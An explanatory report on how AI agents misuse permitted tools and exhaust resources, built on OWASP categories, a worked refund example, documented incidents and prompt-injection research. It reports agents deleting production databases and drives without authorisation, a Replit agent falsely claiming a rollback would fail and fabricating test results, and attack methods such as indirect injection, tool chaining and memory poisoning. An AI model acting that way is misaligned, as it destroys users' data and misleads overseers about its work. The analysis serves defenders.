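# Tool misuse and resource overload in AI agents

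## What are tool misuse and resource overload in AI agents?

Tool misuse and resource overload are two ways AI agents fail. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Tool misuse occurs when an agent does something harmful or unintended with a tool it has permission to use. Resource overload occurs when an agent's activity exhausts money, service quotas, memory or computing capacity. Neither failure requires a break-in, because the agent already has the permissions, and the individual actions often look ordinary in a log.

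The terms "tool misuse" and "resource overload" come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community led by a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its "Top 10" risk lists have become a common baseline for security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. As Microsoft describes the problem, an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would probably not approve.

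### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a customer writes that the lamp in order 48213 arrived broken. The agent's job is to look up the order and refund it. It has one tool that finds orders and another that issues refunds.

The model only takes in text and produces text. The host, the program that runs the agent, does everything else. It builds each input for the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and can refuse them. According to OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, the defining feature of a modern agent is that the language model determines the application's control flow, meaning which step comes next. Some developers still hardcode most of the workflow, though, while others leave nearly all of it to the model.

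The run begins when the host assembles the first input, which contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and a description of each tool. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes (an order number, and for the refund also an amount). Software then splits this text into tokens, which are often parts of words. A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account in one call, and this limit is called the context window. Model providers generally bill by the token, usually at a higher price for output than for input.

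The model answers with a tool call, a structured request containing the lookup tool's name and the number 48213. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet.

The host needs credentials to carry out the call. The order database accepts requests that come with a valid key, and the host uses the shop's key because the customer has none. OWASP groups such keys with machine accounts and service identities as "non-human identities", and warns that they may lack the session-based oversight of a human login.

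The refund tool may well belong to another company, such as a payment provider. Agents can reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which the agent's side acts as a client and the tool's side as a server. Developers like MCP because they don't have to write a new connection for every tool. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, treats this openness as added exposure because agents can take in tools, resources and prompts from outside.

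The lookup returns one lamp, bought for €60 by card. The host appends this result to the history and calls the model again with the full history, from the shop's instructions to the order details, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model returns a refund call for €60, which the host passes to the payment provider. A third model call produces a message to the customer and no tool call, so the host ends the run.

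One refund has taken three model calls and two tool calls. The shop has paid to send its instructions three times and the order details twice. The extra cost is too small to notice in a run this short, but this resending makes the cost of a long run grow faster than its number of tool calls.

### Where the refund goes wrong

Suppose the customer typed 48231 by mistake, or the model searched by surname and picked the wrong one of two results. The host then sends €60 to a stranger. This is tool misuse, even though the refund tool worked as its developers built it, because the order exists and the amount matches the price. The same thing could happen if a customer lied about which order was theirs, or through a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

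Resource overload can start with an ordinary delay. Suppose the order system is slow and replies that the record is not ready, and the model repeats the same lookup until it has made the call 400 times. The repeated lookups change no data and lose no customer money, but each one requires another model call. If each reply adds 200 tokens to the history, the last inputs contain about 80,000 tokens of nearly identical text. The order system may also limit the shop's hourly requests. Once the agent has used those up, the shop cannot look up other customers' orders either.

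OWASP describes larger versions of both. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that the agent reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, a flood of requests makes an agent call an outside service so often that the quota runs out, which blocks legitimate users and leaves the owner with a large bill. The booking attack counts as tool misuse because a single call did the damage, so no limit on the number of calls would have stopped it.

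### Why an ordinary permission check passes both

A typical permission check determines only whether this caller may use this tool with arguments of this form. The wrong refund passes because the agent may issue refunds, the order number is valid, and the amount is no more than the stranger paid. Information about how the person in the chat is related to the order would have exposed the mistake, but the host never gives it to the check.

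*The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of how attackers exploit websites through agents, recommends "binding identity-dependent arguments". In the shop, the host would fill in the customer's account from the login, and the model could not replace it with another.

More detail about each call would not help with the 400 lookups, because the last has the same caller, tool and order number as the first. A check that considers one call at a time must allow the last if it allows the first, which was plainly fine. Only a check that counts calls across the run can distinguish them.

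So any agent needs separate limits on which calls it can make and on how many calls, and how much work, a single run may involve. A cap of ten calls would have ended the loop of lookups early, but it would not have saved the stranger's €60. That needed a check on whose order it was, which would not have stopped the loop.

Some harms arise from the order in which an agent makes its calls. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, gives the example of an agent that exports sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file. Either step can be routine on its own. *The Agent in the Middle* reports one case in which an agent completed an attack by adding preparatory calls that the user's request had left out. However often this happens, checking the opening instruction or the available tools cannot establish that anyone authorised the whole workflow. The host would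 have to judge each call in light of the calls before it.

### OWASP's definitions

The terms "tool misuse" and "resource overload" come from two of the seventeen threats in OWASP's catalogue. T2, Tool Misuse, occurs when attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools within its authorised permissions. T4, Resource Overload, occurs when attackers deliberately exhaust an agent's computing power, its memory or the outside services it depends on, so that it slows down or fails.

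OWASP connects both to its older Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models whether or not it acts as an agent. It relates Tool Misuse to Excessive Agency, the risk that developers give a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It relates Resource Overload to Unbounded Consumption, the risk that an application lets people use unlimited model computation.

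OWASP's newer catalogue lists separate threats for agents because they do more without supervision. Agents keep memory and can delegate work to other agents, which creates more opportunities for misuse. They can also start tasks themselves and spawn further processes, and OWASP links this to "exponential resource consumption". "Exponential" is too strong for an agent stuck on one lookup, but agents that each start several more agents could come close to exponential growth for a while.

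The numbers in these cross-references have since changed. In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, Excessive Agency was LLM06 and Unbounded Consumption was LLM10. OWASP (2026) moved them up to third and sixth in the edition it published in August, as the security vendor Invicti describes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Invicti attributes Excessive Agency's rise to real-world deployments of agents.

The second entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications, ASI02, is called Tool Misuse and Exploitation. OWASP (2025) released this list together with version 1.1 of the threat catalogue and described the two as synchronised, but T2's definition begins with attackers and ASI02's mentions none. According to the ASI02 definition, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, the agent keeps to its authorised privileges but "applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe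 or unintended way". Its examples are "deleting valuable data, over-invoking costly APIs, or exfiltrating information" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another).

Two vendor documents, Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* and a risk framework from LatticeFlow, attribute ASI02 to prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions. Of these, only prompt injection needs an adversary. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 451 agent failure records sorted by OWASP's agentic categories, also interprets ASI02 broadly. It files an incident under ASI02 if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges.

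*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, instead explains ASI02 mainly through attackers who influence which tool the agent picks or what arguments it passes. Accidents also fit awkwardly into other categories. No attacker was involved when a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database, yet OWASP's catalogue files the case under supply chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos uses it to illustrate rogue agents.

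The broader definition is more practical. The stranger receives €60 whether the customer lied or mistyped, and the shop may be unable to tell which from its records. In this report, therefore, tool misuse and resource overload both cover cases where an agent is attacked and cases where it goes wrong without an attacker.

However, none of the ten agentic entries is devoted to resource exhaustion, and ASI02 covers over-invoked APIs only as one example of misuse. A team using only that list might restrict its tools carefully but never set a budget.

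### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for part of this problem. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the party directing it and ends up using that authority on the party's behalf. In the classic example, which Agentic AI Wiki's *Data Exfiltration & Tool Misuse* retells, a user tricks a compiler (a program that translates source code) into writing to a system directory that the compiler has permission to write to but the user does not.

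The support agent is in the compiler's position. The customer has no access to the payment system, but the agent does, through the shop's key. If the customer supplies someone else's order number, the payment provider receives a valid request from the shop and pays. According to OWASP, this happens when an agent lacks proper privilege isolation and cannot distinguish a user's legitimate request from an instruction injected by an attacker. OWASP's definition involves a trick, as the compiler story does, but the mistyped order number produces the same refund without one, because the agent has authority that the customer lacks.

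OWASP's agentic list puts the confused deputy under a different heading, ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. Sotiropoulos's example there is an agent that inherits a powerful credential for the code-hosting site GitHub from another agent during a handoff, then deletes a private repository, or makes it public, at an attacker's request. That agent should never have held the credential, but the support agent is supposed to hold the shop's key, so its wrong refund also fits ASI02. The two categories overlap wherever an agent legitimately has more power than the people it serves, as is usual in customer service.

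*Why Trust Your Agent?* advises developers to treat agents as a new kind of user, with the access controls and logging that human users get. These controls limit what the agent can reach, but they do not by themselves catch the wrong refund, because issuing refunds is part of this agent's role. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends that the host authorise every tool call against a written policy, using both the agent's identity and the context of the user who started the request. The host can then refuse a refund on an order that belongs to somebody else. It would still allow the 400 lookups, because the customer is entitled to see that order however many times the agent requests it.

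## How do agents cause damage with permitted tools when nobody attacks them?

The best-documented accidents involve coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer or servers. Their tools can affect much more than the shop's refund tool can. An agent with access to a command line, which runs typed instructions directly on the machine, can delete almost anything its user can. Developers grant this access because the agent needs it for ordinary work.

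### How a permitted call goes wrong

Sometimes an agent acts on the wrong target. For example, it may mistake a production system, which real customers use, for a test copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, made this mistake and destroyed a developer's production database. Backups restored only part of the data.

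In other accidents, the agent starts with the right target but goes beyond it, for example by emptying a whole drive when the user wanted one folder cleared.

An agent can also cause damage by guessing. A tool call needs a value for every argument, and a model that lacks one can make up a plausible value instead of looking it up. A guessed folder name reaches the host in the same form as a verified one.

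Credentials increase the risk when they allow more than their owner intended. If someone creates a key for a small job and leaves it in a file, an agent that finds the key can do everything the key permits.

Many accidents begin with an obstacle, such as a failed login or a query that returns nothing. The model has to choose a next step, and it may choose one that nobody requested. This is hard to rule out, because people use agents partly to avoid handling every small obstacle themselves. An agent can also break a prohibition that was lost during compaction, which replaces its earlier history with a summary.

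### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran a command that wiped the live data. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent naming the command, which developers normally use to update a database's structure.

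SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent could reach them because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr's team had not realised. Even a careful experiment would therefore have touched the real records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit's system offered no way to enforce it.

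The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but it did. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a description of the rollback feature that explicitly covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation.

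Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the platform creates a production database when a user publishes an app. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

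In the OWASP catalogue's summary of this incident, the agent hallucinates a fake database, deletes the real one, and then produces false test results to hide the failure, but the original reports put the false results earlier. TechTarget dates Lemkin's complaint about fake data, fake reports and lies about a unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code) to 17 July, before the posts about the deletion. Those fabrications covered up bugs. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the falsehood it describes in detail was about recovery. OWASP's diagnosis is better supported than its order of events. It blames insufficient separation between test and production, as does SaaStr's account, and Masad's remedies address the same problem.

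The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, contains a more serious error. It refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

### Deletions that went too far

On 27 November 2025 a developer was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to troubleshoot an unfinished app. Restarting the server required clearing its cache, a store of temporary files, and Windows Central reports that the developer asked the agent to do this. The agent used the Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, with the confirmation prompt turned off. It ran the command on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project's folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*.

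The command emptied the whole drive, and the user said recovery largely failed. Google said it knew of the report and was investigating. When the user asked whether anyone had given permission to delete the drive, the agent answered that nobody had. The user had not wanted the drive deleted, but the computer accepted the command, so the agent did have permission in the technical sense.

Another user described a similar loss on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*. The agent was supposed to clean up a project subfolder but instead targeted the C: drive, which held Windows. The user blames a misread folder path and a default setting that let commands run without supervision. Both accounts come only from the people affected, but they describe the same simple mechanism.

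A case from September 2026 looks similar but has a different cause. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer working on software for analysing stock options. The developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that the developer called the "mirror".

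The mirror contained 614 folders that were really links to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old mirror, the agent followed the links and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, but only about 7,300 of them should have been deleted. The other 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

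The developer had also been using Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, but the deletion destroyed Git's stored copies too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer held the contents needed to restore them. The developer told the story in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and commenters there mostly blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions. That may explain why the loss was so hard to undo, but not why a job with explicit instructions to protect the originals deleted them.

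A simple check on the command's target would have caught the D: drive deletion, because the top of a drive is not a project cache. The same check would probably have allowed the mirror deletion, because the agent was clearing the folder it was supposed to clear and the danger came from where the links led.

### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is Jer Crane's detailed first-hand account of an accident in April 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

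The agent came across credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access key to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but Railway's API also accepted it for deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which was on that volume, along with its backups.

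This call combined almost every kind of mistake described above. The agent made it as a workaround, used a key beyond its purpose and acted on the wrong target. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

The answer that Crane calls a confession is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model writes such an explanation after the event, in reply to an accusing question, and may simply be producing a plausible story. Replit's agent, which said it had "panicked", was also wrong about whether its user could recover the data. The sequence of actions at PocketOS has better support. Abdelwahab's article on Railway's own blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same deletion request and confirms that the agent found the key on the user's machine.

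The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

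Crane blames both companies. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and its instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway required no confirmation before deleting a production volume. Abdelwahab concedes much of the complaint about Railway. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately.

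Crane writes that every Railway key had full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower keys, limited to a workspace, a project or even one environment, but admits that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. This answers only part of Crane's complaint. The narrower keys limit where an agent can act, but Crane had wanted a key that could only change domains. A key limited to the production environment might still have let the agent delete a production volume.

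Another Railway customer's mistake helps to separate the agent's part in the PocketOS deletion from Railway's. On 13 April, eleven days before that deletion, somebody with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the same API call. The customer's appeal on Railway's forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), is in the first person and mentions no agent. A Railway employee answered in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. One wrong choice could therefore lead to disaster through Railway's interface, whoever made it. At PocketOS, however, the agent chose to delete a volume, and that choice had little to do with its assigned task.

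Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. It also promised to make it clearer what each key can do. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible if somebody notices in time, but an agent with the same key can still request the deletion.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon disputes the role its coding agent, Kiro, played in an AWS outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

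In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the event extremely limited and said that storage and databases were unaffected and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon had told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

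The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In both, an engineer had excessive permissions. The *Financial Times* adds that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, is consistent with this. The permissions explain how the agent could delete a working environment, but not why it would choose to.

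It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the deletion before Kiro carried it out. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody did. Amazon's description of Kiro's default settings suggests that somebody either approved the action or had turned approvals off. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the plan and agreed to it. But if the agent acted alone, the engineer's mistake was giving it that freedom, and the agent still chose to delete.

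The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is about where in the company the incident happened, and it leaves open what the tool did.

### Why incident reports give no rate

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require comparing how often agents and people make destructive mistakes when they do similar work with similar permissions. Collecting more incidents would not provide those rates.

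*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security vendor Cyera, describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, so such accidents are not confined to a few famous examples. But the failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs. It would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million runs, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Nobody outside the companies that operate the agents can count the runs with no reported problem, and even those companies may not know which of these runs did unnoticed damage.

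The mirror deletion shows that knowing the number of attempts is not always enough to estimate a failure rate. One of the developer's eleven jobs failed, but 9% is not a reliable estimate because the case became public only after that failure. Developers whose eleven jobs all succeeded had no reason to post about them.

Publicity also distorts the record of accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers the reported loss of a finished season of television. An agent that deletes a scratch file and recreates it a minute later is unlikely to make the news, although the error may be the same. Companies also have reasons to keep accidents private. Popular tools will collect more reports than obscure ones because more people use them, so the number of incidents would be a poor guide to which product is safest.

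Even for known incidents, the recorded severity depends on when the record was written. A record based on Crane's first post would list three months of lost reservations, while one written after Railway's recovery would list a few days of disruption. The OECD entry on Replit has the same problem, and there it is more lasting.

Controlled tests avoid much of this, because the testers decide how many tasks to run and can inspect every action. But a rate from such a test applies only to the conditions of the test. An agent that never meets a failed login has no reason to look for another key, and one whose key opens only a test database cannot delete the real one. Testers also have to decide what to count. They could record the PocketOS case as one destructive call, or they could separately count the search for a key, its use beyond its purpose and the deletion. They would also have to decide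 whether to count an attempt that the host refused. It should probably count when they are judging the model, since the model made the same choice, but not when they are estimating the damage to expect.

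## How can an attacker make an agent misuse its own tools?

An attacker can make an agent use its tools against its owner without stealing a password, because the agent already has the credentials and reads text that outsiders can write. If the model treats any of that text as an instruction, it returns a tool call, and the host runs it with the owner's key. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else.

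This technique, prompt injection, works because the model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the shop's rules, the customer's message and the contents of any web page the agent opens. The host can label the parts, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions in some of them, but the model still has to infer which sentences to treat as instructions. A programmer can pass a customer's text to a database in a slot whose contents the database never runs as a command, but language models have no such slot. OWASP attributes prompt injection to this lack of separation between data and instructions.

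Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request for a month of internal messages. When the user asks for an inbox summary, the agent reads the request and may forward the messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. According to Anthropic, any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed.

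### Where the attacker's text comes from

Sometimes the attacker is the user. A customer can lie to a shop's refund agent or tell it to ignore the shop's rules. An honest user can also introduce an attack by pasting text that someone else wrote, because the host passes on the whole message as the user's own. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as an area where that model behaves differently from its predecessor and developers may need to adapt.

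Most of the research concerns indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text is in a document, email or web page that the agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker only needs to control a small part of what the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public hacking competition in which attackers could insert text in places such as product reviews, code comments and advertisements beside a web page.

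An agent usually opens a document with a tool, so the document's text reaches the model as a tool result. Even when every document is harmless, an attacker who runs the tool's server or can alter its replies can put malicious text in a tool result. OWASP describes an attacker who crafts a reply from an MCP server so that the agent mistakes planted text for trusted information and performs unintended operations.

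A tool's description can mislead an agent before it calls anything, because the model relies on the description when choosing a tool. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker publishes a tool in a shared registry with a misleading or overly broad description. An agent then calls the tool under false assumptions and leaks sensitive data or triggers a privileged operation. Reading the user's request would not expose this attack, because the request is genuine and the misleading description is in the list of tools.

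Stored memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In an OWASP example, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores in memory that chartered flights are free. Later bookings skip payment. If several agents share a memory, one false refund policy can affect customers who never dealt with the attacker. The cause of the damage is also harder to trace when the attack works through memory, because the run that does the damage may contain no outside text, only an entry from the agent's own memory.

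### Harmful values in a permitted call

The simplest misuse is argument manipulation, in which the agent makes a call it is allowed to make, but with values that serve the attacker. In OWASP's example, a booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one. The agent is allowed to book seats, and 500 is a valid number. A limit of, say, ten seats per booking would stop this attack because the harmful value is far outside the normal range.

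The harmful value in a tool call is often an ordinary one. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains the attacker's text, which makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline. The call to mark the message needs little more than an email's identifier, and limiting the allowed values would not help because the assistant may mark any email as read. The host could reject the call only if it knew that the message mattered to the user, or at least that the user had not asked to mark it.

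The organisers chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task, such as this one. An assistant that tried to transfer money while sorting email would be easier to catch.

### The calendar invitation

In tool chaining, the attacker gets the agent to combine tool calls that are each permitted but do harm together. OWASP's example is an office assistant that can read a user's personal data and manage a calendar. An indirect prompt injection makes the assistant search for sensitive information and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation.

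Suppose the user has asked for a summary of the morning's email, one message comes from the attacker, and the information is a list of salaries. The assistant then makes these calls:

| Tool call | What a check of this call can establish | What becomes clear only from the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the morning's email | The user asked for a summary of it | A stranger's text has entered the model's input |
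| Search the user's files for salaries | The user may read these files | The user asked for no such search, and it follows the stranger's email |
| Create an event with an outside guest | The user may invite outsiders | The event's description contains the salaries, and nobody asked for a meeting |

Each call passes because the user could legitimately have made it. The invitation is the call that leaks the data, but people often invite outsiders to meetings, so banning outside guests would make the calendar tool much less useful. A check could scan the invitation's text for private data, but it would have to recognise that data in every form the agent might write it.

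Checking the sequence of calls gives the host more information, but the order alone doesn't show whether an attack is happening. The user might have asked the assistant to find the salaries and invite an outside accountant to discuss them, which would produce nearly the same calls in the same order. The attack differs because the request for the search came from the stranger's email. The host therefore needs to track where an instruction came from as well as which calls the agent has made.

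OWASP's other examples of chaining mostly use email. In one, a customer service agent extracts the records of high-value customers and sends them out through an automated email system. In another, a malformed invoice leads an expenses agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker. Blocking suspicious outgoing email would stop these attacks but not the one that uses a calendar invitation. Any tool that can put text where an outsider will read it can leak data, even if nobody thinks of it as a messaging tool.

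### Attacks on real coding agents

In July 2026, a security researcher who publishes as veganmosfet documented an attack on Claude Code in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*. In the attack, the user asked only for a summary of a code repository that contained a simple introductory file. The attacker's instructions reached the agent through the results of its tool calls. The agent, running the model Claude Fable 5, could end up executing untrusted code without asking the user.

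The attack did not always work. In two of ten trials, the agent inspected the code more carefully and refused to run it, and four trials triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers (separate programs that watch for dangerous content). At other times, the agent inspected the code superficially and then ran it. Veganmosfet thought Fable 5 was probably harder to attack than an earlier model, Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably. Ten trials are too few to give a useful success rate, but they show that a harmless request for a summary could lead the agent to run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

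By September, Anthropic had made a setting called auto mode the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, an attack must get past two safeguards. Programs called prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier then blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. Auto mode is a general defence rather than a fix for the weakness that veganmosfet found. A conventional fix may not exist, because the agent's tools worked as designed and the model misjudged a piece of text.

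OWASP reports that an attacker added a prompt to the code repository of Amazon's coding agent Q. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0. The release affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, although the prompt failed to work as intended. A vendor can fix this kind of problem conventionally, by withdrawing the bad release and shipping a clean one. But the prompt also had more authority than any web page, because it came as part of the product that the developers had chosen to install.

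### What replaced the tests of 2024

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, established the usual way to measure these attacks. The tester gives a tool-using agent an ordinary job, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and counts how often the agent follows it. InjecAgent also sorts the attacks by the kind of harm they do.

Scores on fixed tests of this sort now reveal little about the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to distinguish them. A good score can also mislead. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, have easily beaten defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of 0%. A model may do well on an old list of attacks only because its developers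 have had time to train against them.

Testers have responded by collecting new attacks from people and by training AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to attack. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that collected attacks from people. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called specialised tools, such as those for shopping or healthcare, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

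In most scenarios, an attack counts as a success in these figures only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. The rate of harmful actions alone was higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company worried about lost money or data.

In other ways the competition overstated the danger. The attackers could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The competition did not test attackers who adapt over several turns with the same agent.

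The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack developed against one company's agent may therefore work on another's.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

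### The newest models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that it keeps updating. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the lowest rate of any model from another developer. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%.

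The updates make scores from different months hard to compare. In the summer, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a fifteen-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, less than half the model's later figure. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began running the tests with its blocking classifiers switched on, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 had become weaker.

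Even an updated list of attacks doesn't adapt during a test, so for a harder test Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it learns what works. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

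| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 was the second most resistant of these models to the original attacker and the least resistant to the stronger one, so a success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

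Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it uses for the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts risk detection. These are good reasons not to expect a 57% success rate in ordinary use, but they are weaker for popular products, because an attacker can buy the same coding agent and practise on it in private.

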